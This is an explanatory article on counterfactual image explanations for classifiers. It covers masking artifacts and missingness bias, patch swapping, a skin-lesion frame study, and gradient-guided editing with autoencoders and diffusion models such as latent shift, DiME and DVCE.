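# Editing images to explain a classifier, and how edit artifacts distort its outputs

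## What is a counterfactual image, and what should it show about a classifier?

An image classifier is a model that takes a picture and returns a score for each of several classes, such as species of bird. Its decision is the class with the highest score. The classifier computes these scores using millions of learned weights, and reading the weights is almost no help in understanding why it classified a particular photograph as a jay. A counterfactual image is a copy of the photograph, edited to test what affects the classifier's scores. Someone gives the copy to the same classifier and compares the two sets of scores. If the decision changes, something in the edit caused the change.

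*Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues, 2024) discusses a photograph of a jay that a classifier labels correctly. An editing algorithm altered the photograph until the classifier labeled it "bulbul", a different songbird. The result looks real and resembles the original, but it doesn't show which features led the classifier to choose "bulbul", because the algorithm changed the head, the feathers, the texture of the branch and the copyright caption together. When Sobieski and colleagues allowed changes only to the head, the label still became "bulbul", and the same happened when they allowed changes only to the body. Changing either region alone can therefore be enough to change the label of this photograph, which can't be learned from the first edited image.

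Developers want counterfactual images mainly for finding a model's mistakes, but people might also learn from them. In *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019) taught 26 graduate students to tell similar bird species apart and varied the feedback after a wrong answer. Students who saw which part of the bird would have to look different scored 78.8% on a later test, compared with 74.3% for those who saw a heat map of the important region and 71.1% for those who learned only that they were wrong. The study only hints at a benefit, because the lead over no explanation was significant only at the 87% confidence level and the lead over the heat map at 51%.

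### The objective and its four requirements

A counterfactual explanation is a small, realistic change to an input that moves the classifier's decision to a chosen class, the target class. The idea entered machine learning through Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, who had loans in mind: the bank refused you at an income of £30,000, and at £45,000 it would have accepted. Write f for the classifier, x for the original and x' for the edited copy. The standard objective is then to find the x' that minimises

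loss(f(x'), target) + λ · distance(x, x')

The loss is large while the classifier's output is far from the target, and the distance grows as the copy departs from the original. The number λ weights the distance against the loss. The optimiser adjusts the picture and keeps the classifier's weights fixed, which is the reverse of training. It uses the gradient to find the direction in which to change each pixel to lower the objective. Wachter and colleagues put the weight on the loss instead, and raised it step by step until the output was close enough to the target.

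Researchers usually want a counterfactual image to meet four criteria, which *Text-to-Image Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) lists. The edit must flip the classifier's decision (validity), which is measured by the flip rate over many images. The edit should also be small overall (proximity) and change few things (sparsity), and the resulting image should look real.

The formula includes the first two directly, and the choice of distance can add sparsity, but nothing in it requires realism. An early example from Wachter and colleagues shows the consequence. Their network predicted law students' first-year grades from earlier grades, an exam score and race, which the data coded as 0 or 1. They searched for the nearest inputs with an average predicted grade, and the search returned students whose race was 0.3, 0.9 or −0.4. They fixed this by forcing the variable to be 0 or 1. A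 similar fix isn't possible for images, because nobody can write down which grids of pixels are possible photographs.

The four requirements are also in tension with each other. Staying close to the original makes it harder to flip the prediction. The software paper *counterfactuals* (2023) points out that an input near the original tends to get a similar prediction. Making a small change is also a different goal from changing few pixels. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1. Changing 10,000 pixels by 0.01 each gives a total change of 100, and so does changing 100 pixels by 1 each. Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, is 1 for the first edit and 10 for the second. Minimising it therefore favours a faint change across the whole image over a clear change in one spot. This is one reason Wachter and colleagues recommended summing absolute differences,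 which tends to leave most variables untouched.

For explanation, the clear change is usually better. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (Bender, Herrmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a face on the border between "smiling" and "serious", where a decisive change to the mouth tells a viewer more than faint changes to unrelated pixels. The choice of distance also affects measured results. ACE, a method proposed in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2023), can use either distance, and *CLEAR* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports results for both versions on celebrity portraits. Both flipped a smile classifier's decision 95% of the time. With absolute differences, the edited faces had a Fréchet inception distance (FID, a measure of how far a set of generated images is from a set of real ones) of 3.2,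 against 6.9 with the Euclidean version, and the edits changed an average of 1.6 facial attributes, against 1.9.

However, changing few pixels is not the same as changing few aspects of a scene. Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, observe that a sparsity penalty would rule out a change of lighting, which a viewer sees as a single change even though it alters every pixel.

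Making an edit realistic can conflict with flipping the classifier's prediction. A generative model pushes the edit towards a natural image, while the classifier's gradient pushes it towards the target class, and Zeng and colleagues note that these directions may oppose each other. More realism is also not always better. If a classifier relies on the background when it should rely on the object, Bender and colleagues prefer a rough image that reveals this to a polished one that hides it.

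### Counterfactual and adversarial changes

The objective does not require the change to be visible. A 256 by 256 pixel colour picture consists of roughly 200,000 numbers, and changing many of them, each by too little to see, can change the score a lot. An adversarial perturbation is a change of this kind that flips the decision without changing what the image shows. With a suitable distance measure, searching for one is the same as searching for a counterfactual, and Wachter and colleagues called the result "a counterfactual by a different name".

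*The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) gives a reason why this affects images more than loan applications. Real photographs fill a tiny part of the space of possible pixel grids. The classifier has learned only from that part and extrapolates everywhere else. Training images of different classes lie far apart, so the nearest grid with a different label is probably an odd variation of the original, unlike the training images. The nearest real picture of the other class is much further away.

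The usual remedy is an extra condition. Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues (2026), in *CounterFlow*, state that the plain objective yields an adversarial example. They then require the edited image to have at least a minimum probability ε among real images of the target class:

minimise distance(x, x') subject to f(x') = target and q(x') ≥ ε

where q is the distribution of real pictures of that class. Nobody knows q for photographs, so a generative model has to stand in for it.

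Researchers disagree about whether counterfactuals and adversarial examples differ in principle. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, argue that they are formally equivalent and that the difference lies in meaning, because a person understands "income" but not the brightness of one pixel. Freiesleben responds with a hypothetical classifier that is always right about handwritten digits. Starting from a 3, the search can still find a counterfactual, a 9 that looks like that 3. It cannot find an adversarial example, because the classifier would have to misclassify it, so the two concepts cannot be the same.

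This seems right as a definition, but it helps less in practice because the classifiers that people want to explain make mistakes. Suppose an edit replaces the forest behind the jay with a garden and the decision becomes "bulbul". The new label is wrong because the bird is still a jay, but this is exactly the kind of edit a developer would want to see. An edit's value as an explanation depends on whether it changed something that a person can see and name.

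Bender and colleagues point out that a classifier's score has local quirks even among realistic images, so the nearest realistic image that flips the classifier may exploit one of them. Bender and Morik (2026), in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*, measured this problem by training a second network from scratch to imitate the classifier. They counted only the edits that moved both networks to the target class, reasoning that a change tuned to one network's weights should not carry over to another. On artificial images of a small square against a background, three well-known methods that use generative models scored 6.0%, 0.0% and 6.5%, and the best method scored 36%. Edits that failed to flip the first classifier also lower these scores, so not every failure comes from exploiting a quirk, and results on photographs may differ. Still, the scores are low enough that a flip rate measured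 on the original classifier alone looks like weak evidence.

### Searching for a flip and testing a feature

People make counterfactual images for two purposes. One is to find any change that flips the classifier's decision. The user names only the target class, and an algorithm searches for the change, usually guided by the classifier's gradient. The algorithm produces only an image, so the viewer has to work out what changed.

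The other purpose is to test a feature. The user picks a feature, such as glasses or the background, edits only that, and measures the change in the classifier's output, f(x') − f(x). The decision need not flip, and a change near zero is also a finding. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (Shukla, 2025) illustrates the principle with a well-known hiring experiment in which university staff received identical CVs under the name John or Jennifer and favoured John.

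The two purposes support different conclusions, as Wachter and colleagues explain using the example of race. If the nearest counterfactual changes a person's race, the decision depended on race. If it leaves race unchanged, the decision may still have depended on race, because the search finds only some of the things a decision depends on. Testing whether race matters requires changing it and checking whether the decision changes.

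Changing one named feature of an image is harder than swapping a name on a CV. Some researchers look for a direction in a generative model's internal representation that corresponds to age or glasses and move the image along it. Bender and Morik split the representation into components and reverse one at a time. Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, let users switch named concepts on and off while the model generates the image. All of these methods must avoid entangled edits, which change several features at once and make it impossible to tell which one caused the classifier's response. In one of Bender and Morik's examples, an edit aimed at a "blond hair" classifier changes the eyebrows as well as the hair.

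A search optimises against the classifier, so it will find the classifier's weak spots whether or not they mean anything to a person. A feature test that edits the image without using the classifier avoids this problem, but it works only if the editor changed the named feature and little else.

### The models involved

An **autoencoder** is a pair of networks. The encoder compresses a picture into a list of numbers, called a code, and the decoder rebuilds the picture from it. Changing the code before decoding it edits the picture. If the code is unchanged, the output is the reconstruction, which is close to the original but rarely identical. Goldwasser and Hooker compressed 784-pixel images of digits into 64 numbers and followed the classifier's gradient in that code, which turned a 4 into a 9 by curling and extending its left prong. Farid, Schrodi and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diffusion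 Counterfactual Explanations*, tried the same on an autoencoder for photographs and got only imperceptible, adversarial changes. Presumably a code rich enough to keep fine detail can also hold adversarial detail.

A **GAN**, or generative adversarial network, also consists of two networks. The generator turns a code into a picture, and the discriminator is trained to distinguish the generator's pictures from real ones. The network is called "adversarial" because the two train against each other, which is unrelated to adversarial perturbations. Many GANs have no encoder, so editing a real photograph first requires finding a code that reproduces it, a step called inversion.

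A **diffusion model** is a network trained to remove random noise that has been gradually added to real pictures. Repeated denoising can then turn pure noise into a new picture. To edit an existing picture, one adds only part of the noise, so that much of the original layout survives, and steers the denoising towards the desired change. *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2022) introduced this approach to counterfactuals, using the classifier's gradient to steer the denoising. Latent diffusion models add and remove noise in an autoencoder's code instead of in the pixels, which takes less computation but adds the autoencoder's reconstruction errors.

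**Inpainting** is the task of generating new content inside a marked region so that it fits the surroundings. Both GANs and diffusion models can do it. The head-only and body-only edits of the jay were inpainting with the added condition that the classifier's decision change to "bulbul".

The classifier is often a **vision transformer**, a network that cuts the image into small squares and represents each by a vector called a patch token. A 224 × 224 pixel image cut into 16 × 16 pixel squares gives 14 × 14 = 196 tokens. In every layer, the network recomputes each token as a weighted mixture of information from all the tokens, so a change in one square can affect the computation for every other square from the first layer on. An attention map is a picture of the weights in this mixture.

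### Edit artifacts

All of these editors change more than the user wants. An edit artifact is any unintended change, visible or not, that the editing process makes. Autoencoders produce artifacts because they reconstruct the whole image, including regions that should stay unchanged. Masks also produce artifacts. *FiRe* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) blurs the borders of its editable region because hard borders can leave traces after blending.

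The trouble is that the classifier receives the whole edited image. In terms of pixels,

x' = x + intended change + artifact

and the response f(x') − f(x) belongs to the sum. In general one cannot divide it into two shares either, because classifiers are not linear. An artifact might do nothing by itself and still tip a decision that the intended change had brought to the border.

In a feature test the user's intended change is clear, but in a search nobody names the change beforehand, so it can be hard to say what counts as an artifact. The altered copyright caption on the jay looks like an editing artifact, but it could be part of what the classifier learned if many of the bulbuls in the training data came from one photographer who captioned every picture in the same style. The caption could then be the most useful thing in the edited image. Inspecting the image more closely would not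 settle the question, so one would have to restore the original caption and run the classifier again.

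## What goes wrong when part of an image is blanked out or pasted over?

The simplest way to test whether a classifier uses part of a picture is to cover that part and run the classifier again. If a photograph shows a dog in its owner's arms, covering the owner in black shows whether the label changes. People also fill the region with random noise, solid grey or a blurred copy of itself. These edits need no generative model and leave every pixel outside the region unchanged.

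Most classifiers cannot skip a region of an image. They process black pixels like any others, and a black shape may resemble something in the training data. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) named the resulting distortion missingness bias. In the dog photograph, the intended change is removing the owner, and the black shape is an edit artifact.

### Black squares and crossword puzzles

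Jain and colleagues took 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of pictures sorted into 1,000 classes, and divided each into 196 squares of 16 × 16 pixels. They blackened more and more of the squares and gave the results to a ResNet-50, a common convolutional network (one that slides small filters across the image). The network labeled a photograph of a flatworm "crossword puzzle" when the black squares were scattered at random, and "jigsaw puzzle" and "cliff dwelling" when they were selected in two other ways.

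To see whether such errors were systematic, they first looked at how the predictions spread over the classes. If p_c is the share of images that the network assigns to class c, the entropy of the predictions is

H = −Σ p_c log p_c

With natural logarithms, the entropy H of the predicted labels is about 6.9 when all 1,000 classes are equally common and 0 when every image gets the same label. ImageNet's test photographs are spread evenly over the classes, so a good classifier's entropy should stay near 6.9. The ResNet's entropy fell steeply as the number of black squares increased, because its predictions became concentrated in a few classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Lost evidence alone would explain more errors, but not why they were concentrated in classes like maze.

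They also tried blackening the least important squares first, as ranked by a saliency map, which estimates how much each pixel matters to the output. The predictions still flipped quickly. Saliency is only a rough guide to importance, so a few of those squares may have mattered, but probably not enough to explain the result.

For images whose label had changed, the last measurement was the distance between the old and new labels in WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy of meanings. For example, "sea slug" is closer to "flatworm" than "crossword puzzle" is. Once a quarter of the image was black, the ResNet's new labels had little relation to the picture, so it was no longer making a sensible guess from what remained visible.

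A later experiment shows how much the pattern of blackened squares matters. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2022) averaged a ResNet-50's accuracy over all amounts of blackening. The average was 0.34 when the most salient squares were blackened first and 0.18 when the order was random. Blackening the best evidence first did less harm, presumably because salient squares lie together and leave one compact black area, while scattered squares look like a maze.

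Other fillings don't solve the problem. Jain and colleagues got similar results when they used the dataset's average colour, one random colour per image, or a random colour for every pixel. Blurring reduced the bias, but it left so much of the content in place that they could still roughly tell what entirely blurred photographs showed. Balasubramanian and Feizi add that a classifier may tolerate blur or noise in a region and still depend heavily on it. An unchanged score after blurring is therefore weak evidence that the region doesn't matter.

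### The effect on explanations

Several explanation tools work by blanking out regions, so they inherit the bias. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) is one of the best known. It switches random sets of regions off, records the classifier's score each time, and fits a linear model to the results:

score ≈ w₀ + Σ wᵢzᵢ

Here zᵢ is 1 if region i is visible and 0 if it is off, and the weight wᵢ is the region's importance. Jain and colleagues used 1,000 such variations per image. If black squares affect the score in ways unrelated to the content they hide, the weights include that effect too.

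They ran LIME with eight filling colours and compared the lists of most important squares. For the ResNet, lists from two different colours agreed hardly more than random lists would. They then tried a common check on explanations, which removes the top-ranked squares and counts how many predictions flip. A good list should flip predictions faster than a bad one, but the ResNet's own list did no better than a random list or one made for a different kind of network. This result counts against the check at least as much as against LIME, because the check also blackens squares.

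One remedy is to train the network on blacked-out pictures so that they are no longer unfamiliar. When Jain and colleagues retrained the ResNet with half the squares missing, its predictions became much more stable, and its own LIME list now beat the others. But retraining takes a lot of computation, and it produces a new network. Someone who wants to know why the original classifier called a bird a jay learns only why the retrained one would.

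### Dropping tokens

Another option, with a vision transformer, is to remove the unwanted region without filling the gap. Each patch token includes a code for its square's position, and the later layers accept any number of tokens, so Jain and colleagues deleted the region's tokens and passed on the rest with their position codes unchanged. If the region doesn't line up with the grid of squares, their method deletes every token the region touches, and so removes slightly more than the user asked for.

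When large parts of the image were removed, the predictions of ViT-S, a transformer about the size of the ResNet-50, stayed spread over the classes and mostly did not change. When a label did change, it was usually to a related one. Retraining with half the tokens missing made little difference, which suggests that the original network already handled missing tokens well. In the check on explanations, removing the regions on the transformer's own LIME list changed its predictions fastest, while removing those on the random list changed few.

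This comparison changes both the network and the method of removal, so it can't show which helped. An additional experiment partly separates them. A ViT-S with ordinary black squares already did much better than the ResNet on all three measures, and dropping tokens improved its results further, so some of the benefit comes from the transformer itself.

### Later tests

Balasubramanian and Feizi brought a similar idea to convolutional networks. Their method, layer masking, hides the region at every layer of the network instead of only in the image. Before each filter runs, it extends the visible values a short way into the gap by averaging their neighbours, to avoid creating a sharp edge. It then records which outputs still depend on visible pixels and discards the others. The method requires no retraining, and it raised the ResNet-50's average accuracy from 0.18 to 0.58 when squares were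 removed in random order.

They also found that the outline of a covered object can reveal what it is, as when a black patch is shaped like sunglasses. To measure this, they cut each mask into quarters and moved every quarter to the opposite corner of the image, which kept the colour and the total covered area but destroyed the outline. With black or grey filling, the network recognised some covered objects partly by their outlines, so a tester would have overestimated how much it relied on the surroundings. Colour could lead to an underestimate instead, because under a black mask the network often mistook a prairie grouse for a black grouse. Training on images with grey patches made the network tolerate grey squares, but for classes such as sunglasses it still used the outline.

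Medical images provide a harder test of transformers. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a brain scan that a vision transformer correctly labels "tumor". When they blacked out irrelevant parts of the scan, the label became "healthy", although the tumour was still in plain view. They measure the bias by comparing the share of images in each class before blanking, p_c, with the share afterwards, q_c:

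bias = Σ q_c log(q_c / p_c)

This measure of bias is 0 if the shares stay the same and grows as they diverge. With black squares, it was 0.170 for the chest X-rays and 0.118 for the brain scans. Sridhar and colleagues then made the transformer ignore the missing squares, following Jain and colleagues. The bias fell only to 0.150 for the X-rays and rose to 0.140 for the brain scans.

These numbers weaken the claim that dropping tokens avoids the problem, but part of the shift they measure is a correct response to missing content, since a scan that has lost its tumour should look healthier. That can't be the whole explanation, because Sridhar and colleagues saw the skew even when they left the central squares intact, where tumours are most likely to be. Still, it's unclear how much of the remaining 0.150 is bias. This is less of a problem with ImageNet, because none of its classes means "nothing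 found".

Their own remedy adjusts the classifier's output without changing its weights. They replace the list of class scores, z, with Wz + b, choosing W and b so that a blanked image gets the label the classifier gave the complete one. This reduced the bias on chest X-rays to 0.009, compared with 0.027 for retraining. Some of that reduction is to be expected, because the correction learns to restore the original labels even when the evidence for them has been blanked out. *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* reports that a classifier's confidence also becomes unreliable on images altered in this way, and likewise recalibrates it.

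Token dropping is also used to find classifiers' mistakes. In *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025) remove one token at a time and record how far the score for the correct class falls. They check whether the influential tokens lie inside the box that annotators drew around the object. In some ImageNet photographs, the most influential tokens lay on a watermark. Removing single tokens can miss a clue that appears in several places, because the remaining copies may keep the score high.

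Even where it works well, dropping tokens can only remove content. It can show that a classifier needs the jay's head to label the image "jay", but not what kind of head would change the label to "bulbul". The result is a photograph with holes rather than a picture of an alternative. The holes can't be finer than the token grid, and because each token is either present or absent, a search can't follow the classifier's gradient in small steps. The position codes of the remaining tokens may also reveal the gap's outline. Testing alternatives requires filling the gap. Generative inpainting can do this, but Balasubramanian and Feizi warn that a model used to fill in a dog's missing snout may well paint another snout.

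### Swapping in parts of another photograph

Goyal and colleagues, who ran the bird-teaching experiment described earlier, take the new content from a real photograph. They use the image to explain, x, and a "distractor" image, d, which the classifier assigns to the target class. They then look for the smallest set of regions that changes the classifier's decision when copied from d into x.

The copying happens inside the network. Split the classifier into a first part h, which turns an image into a grid of features, and a second part g, which turns the features into class scores. For their bird classifier the grid has 7 × 7 cells, each holding 512 numbers. The edited features are

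h* = (1 − a) ∘ h(x) + a ∘ P h(d)

where a is a list of 49 zeros and ones that marks the cells to replace, and P rearranges the distractor's cells so that any of them can go anywhere. The symbol ∘ means that each entry of a multiplies the whole of its cell. Trying every possible set of swaps would take too long. Instead, the algorithm tries all 49 × 49 = 2,401 single swaps, keeps the one that raises the target class's score most, and repeats until the decision changes. This took 5.3 swaps on average when the target was a similar species and 7.4 when it was a random one.

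The search can't create a faint adversarial pattern, because the features come from real photographs. There are also no pasted edges, since the classifier never receives the composite pictures that Goyal and colleagues print as illustrations. However, each cell contains information from pixels well beyond its own square, so swapping a "beak" cell may also transfer some of the face or background. Swapping avoids the black square, but the second half of the network may still receive a mixture of features unlike any it has processed before.

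It also doesn't guarantee a sensible edit. The chosen cells lay on the bird 97% of the time, but the two swapped cells showed the same body part only 20% of the time. In one example, the algorithm replaced a bird's head with another bird's legs. This swap may well raise the score for the target species, but a viewer learns little from it about how the species differ.

Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues (2022), in *Making Heads or Tails*, therefore reward swaps between matching parts. A second network, which learned from images without labels, judges how similar two cells are in content. The algorithm then picks the swap that maximises

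log(probability of the target class) + λ · log(similarity)

with λ = 0.4. The classifier's own features would be a poor judge of similarity, because its training pushes different species apart even where they show the same part. The similarity score influences which swap the algorithm chooses but not how the classifier responds to it. Vandenhende and colleagues also draw on several distractor images, and discard the 90% of pairs that match least before running the classifier. Their swaps matched in meaning 27% more often than those of a competing method, and the search was about ten times faster.

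Patches of background can also match each other, and Zhang, Yin and Lee (2025), in *Semantic Prioritization in Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, object that the earlier methods sometimes swap them. They use a segmentation model to restrict the search to the object. This makes the explanations easier to read, but it could hide the mistakes that developers are looking for. If a classifier recognises a seabird by the water behind it, a search limited to the bird will return a beak or a wing instead of the water.

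### Black frames on skin lesions

Mikołajczyk, Grochowski and Kwasigroch (2020) combined blanking and pasting to study a skin-cancer classifier in *Towards explainable classifiers using the counterfactual approach*. They first grouped photographs of skin lesions by appearance and by the regions that influenced the classifier. One group contained many pictures with black frames, which some dermatologists' instruments produce, and another contained many with rulers. Removing these objects is difficult, so the researchers added them to other photographs and compared the classifier's scores.

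Mikołajczyk and colleagues found that adding a black frame to 884 images of benign lesions raised the number classified as malignant from 31 to 228, an increase of 22 percentage points. The frame changed the average score for benign lesions by 32 percentage points, although it usually covered no part of the lesion. A ruler changed the score by 1.2 points, and a red circle, which never occurs in the original data, changed it by 1.5.

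They conclude that the classifier is biased towards classifying framed images as malignant. That is plausible, because real photographs contain frames, and the classifier could have learned the association if framed lesions in its training data were more often malignant. They also cite an experiment by Bissoto and colleagues, who covered the lesions with black boxes and trained a network on what was left. The network still distinguished benign from malignant lesions well above chance, so skin-lesion datasets contain clues outside the lesion.

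But the frame is also a large area of black pixels, and black pixels alone led a classifier to label ImageNet photographs "crossword puzzle". The added frames also all had the same size and position, unlike real ones. The red circle shows that not every pasted object moves the score, but it changes far fewer pixels than a frame does, so the classifier could still be responding to the amount of black. The direction of the change doesn't identify the cause either. Black areas pushed the brain-scan classifier towards "healthy" and this one towards "malignant", and either shift could come from a learned association or simply from unfamiliar input.

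Several checks would help to decide whether the classifier learned to associate frames with malignancy. The easiest is to count how often frames occur with benign and malignant lesions in the training data. One could also crop real frames out of photographs, and crop frameless photographs by the same amount to account for the closer view. If the malignant score falls only for the photographs that had frames, the classifier responds to real frames as well as pasted ones. A third check is to retrain the classifier without framed photographs. If a pasted frame still raises the score, the cause can't be an association learned from frames.

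A learned bias seems the more likely explanation because frames are common in such data, but both causes may contribute. The rise from 31 to 228 measures only the response to one particular pasted frame. Finding out how many patients with naturally framed photographs would get a wrong result requires testing photographs with real frames.

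## How do generative models find an edit that flips the decision?

A generative model can draw content that a black square or pasted patch can't provide, such as a new head for the jay. But it can redraw a bird in many ways, and it contains no information about which of them would change a particular classifier's decision. That information comes from the classifier's gradient, which gives, for each number in the input, the rate at which the target class's score rises as that number increases. Using the gradient alone tends to produce an adversarial perturbation, so researchers combine it with a generative model.

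### Following the gradient in pixels

The most direct search changes every pixel value by a small amount η in whichever direction raises the score:

x' = x + η · sign(∇ₓ score(x))

Here score(x) is the target class's score, and "sign" turns each entry of the gradient into +1 or −1. Oueslati and colleagues point out that a standard adversarial attack uses the same formula. Invisible changes to many pixels can add up to a large change in the score. As a rough example, suppose that moving one of the 196,608 numbers in a 256 × 256 pixel colour image through its whole range, from 0 to 1, would change the score by 0.01. Moving all of them by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file, then raises the score by 196,608 × 0.01 / 255 ≈ 7.7. If the other scores stay the same, the odds of the target class grow about 2,200-fold.

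The result also looks like faint noise. Drawing a different beak requires changing hundreds of pixels together, but the gradient gives only the effect of changing each pixel while the others stay fixed. In ordinary classifiers, this effect varies erratically from one pixel to the next, so the changes do too.

One remedy is an adversarially robust classifier, which developers train on perturbed images until such static no longer changes its decisions. Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues note in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) that following a robust classifier's gradient produces visible features of the target class, although sometimes with artifacts. But robust classifiers are less accurate, so the classifier someone wants to explain usually isn't robust.

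### Latent shift

Cohen, Brooks and colleagues (2021), in *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift*, moved the search from the pixels to an autoencoder's code. Their method, latent shift, encodes the image, moves the code along the gradient of the classifier's score, and decodes the result:

z = E(x)

z' = z + λ · ∂f(D(z))/∂z

x' = D(z')

E is the encoder, D is the decoder, and λ sets how far the code moves. The classifier runs on the decoded image, D(z), and the gradient passes back through the decoder to the code, z. The chain rule multiplies this gradient by the decoder's derivatives, which measure how each pixel responds to each number in the code. This removes any noise from the gradient that changing the code could not produce in the image.

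The autoencoder and the classifier do not have to be trained together, so Cohen and colleagues could use one autoencoder with three existing chest X-ray classifiers. They made short animations by varying λ, in which the heart might grow and shrink as the score for "enlarged heart" changes.

With a large code, the changes were spotty and did not clearly alter the disease. A smaller code changed the size of the whole heart, but when the code was too small, details such as ribs disappeared. This fits the adversarial changes that Farid and colleagues got from their autoencoder for photographs. A small code removes the noise, but it also hides any fine feature that the decoder cannot draw, even if the classifier relies on it.

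Cohen and colleagues also tested whether the animations help doctors. Two radiologists judged 240 positive predictions, half of them wrong, once with ordinary heat maps and once with latent shift. With latent shift, their confidence in the correct predictions rose by 0.15 points on a five-point scale. Their confidence in the wrong ones also rose, by 0.04 points, which could be chance. The animations were somewhat more convincing than the heat maps, but there is no sign that they helped the radiologists catch errors.

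Latent shift computes the gradient once and follows it in a straight line. Goldwasser and Hooker recompute it after every small step and stop as soon as the score reaches the desired value. They use no distance penalty, since the path starts at the original and ends at the first image that reaches that score. Their method accepts ready-made generators such as StyleGAN3, a GAN known for realistic faces, but a real photograph must then be inverted before it can be edited.

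### Classifier guidance in diffusion models

Since 2022, most new methods have used diffusion models, which produce more realistic pictures than simple autoencoders. To edit a photograph x, a diffusion method first mixes it with random noise n:

x_t = √a_t · x + √(1 − a_t) · n

The number a_t falls from almost 1 at the first noise level to almost 0 at the last. A network called the denoiser predicts the noise in x_t, and the sampler uses this prediction to compute a slightly cleaner image, x_{t−1}.

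Classifier guidance adds a push towards the target class at each step. It follows from Bayes' rule, by which the probability of an image given a class is proportional to the probability of the image times the probability of the class given the image. Taking logarithms and then gradients turns the product into a sum:

∇ log p(x_t | target) = ∇ log p(x_t) + ∇ log f(target | x_t)

The first term on the right points towards more natural images, and the denoiser supplies it. The classifier supplies the second. Each guided step is then

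x_{t−1} = ordinary denoising step + s · σ_t² · ∇ log f(target | x_t)

where σ_t² is the variance of the noise at that step and s is the strength of the guidance. Most methods also subtract the gradient of a distance to the original photograph. The denoising tends to remove any static that the classifier's gradient adds, while larger, coherent changes can survive to the end. The random noise affects which features appear, so Farid and colleagues recommend making several edits of the same photograph.

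However, an ordinary classifier learns from clean photographs, and x_t is full of noise. The classifier's gradient on x_t reflects how it extrapolates to unfamiliar input, much like its response to black squares. The original form of guidance used a classifier trained on noisy images, but Jeanneret and colleagues note that the need for such training severely limits the method's use for explanation, because the classifier being explained has rarely had it.

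### Giving the classifier a clean image

DiME, the 2022 method of Jeanneret and colleagues, solves this by brute force. At every step it denoises x_t all the way to a clean picture, runs the classifier on that picture, and uses the resulting gradient to guide one step of the main process. Tracing the gradient back through the whole chain of denoising steps would take too much memory. Instead, they treat the clean picture as if the mixing formula connected it directly to x_t, which gives

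∇ loss with respect to x_t ≈ (1/√a_t) · ∇ loss with respect to the clean picture

DiME starts from noise level 60 on a scale of 200. Reaching a clean picture takes 60 denoising steps from level 60, 59 from level 59, and so on, for a total of 1,830 runs of the denoiser per edited image. But the edits looked much more real than those from earlier methods. On small celebrity portraits, DiME's edits for a smile classifier had an FID of 3.2, compared with 29.4 for the best earlier method in the comparison.

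A cheaper repair estimates the clean picture in one step. If the network predicts the noise n̂, the mixing formula can be solved for the photograph:

x̂ = (x_t − √(1 − a_t) · n̂) / √a_t

This estimate comes from Tweedie's formula, a result from statistics, and is the average of all the clean pictures that could have produced the noisy one. When there is a lot of noise, many different mouths are possible and their average is a blur. So although the estimate takes little compute, it is poor at the steps where large changes are still possible.

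*Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (2023) replaced DiME's inner loop with this estimate, so the number of denoiser runs grows linearly with the number of steps instead of quadratically. Zeng and colleagues report that the faster version flipped the smile classifier slightly more often than DiME (99.0% against 97.2%) but had a worse FID (4.2 against 3.2).

### A robust model as a helper

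Augustin and colleagues had already used the one-step estimate in DVCE (2022), a method for ImageNet classifiers, and found that it wasn't enough. When they guided the diffusion with the gradient of Swin, an ordinary vision transformer, the images hardly changed, although Swin gave the target class high confidence for some of them. A clean input removes one source of bad gradients, but an ordinary classifier's gradient is erratic even on clean images.

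DVCE therefore brings in a second, adversarially robust classifier. At each step it computes the gradients of both. If the angle between them is at most 30°, it uses the robust gradient. Otherwise it turns the robust gradient towards the ordinary one until the angle is 30°. Geometrically, this projects the robust gradient onto a cone around the ordinary one:

u = cos 30° · v + sin 30° · w⊥

Here v is the ordinary classifier's gradient and w⊥ is the part of the robust gradient perpendicular to v, both scaled to length 1. A small step along u still raises the score of the classifier under study, because the angle is well below 90°.

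DVCE's edits had an FID of 17.6, compared with 25.6 and 27.9 for two earlier methods. Twenty machine-learning researchers found meaningful features of the target class in 62% of DVCE's edits, compared with 48% and 39% for the earlier methods. But Augustin and colleagues ran these comparisons on a robust classifier, which needs no helper, so the results don't measure how well the cone works. A batch of six images took five minutes with the cone and three without it. The cone also requires a robust model trained on similar images.

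Farid and colleagues object that the robust helper model puts its own features into the explanation. When they edited 100 images, the angle between the two gradients exceeded 60° in 97.7% of cases, so DVCE applies the projection nearly all the time. Unrelated gradients would give a similar result, since two random directions in 196,608 dimensions are almost perpendicular. They also ran DVCE with the robust model alone, and the images looked much the same as with the classifier included.

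At 30° the ordinary gradient still makes up the larger part of u, with a weight of 0.87 against 0.5. But if that part is mostly static, the visible features come mostly from the helper. An experiment by Augustin and colleagues is consistent with this. When they reduced the helper's influence by narrowing the cone to 15° or less, the edits often contained no features of the target class.

Two of their other experiments support DVCE. In one, they paired three ordinary classifiers with three different robust helpers. Changing the helper altered the edits about as little as changing the random noise did, so the edits don't come from the quirks of one helper. But the three robust models may have learned the same features.

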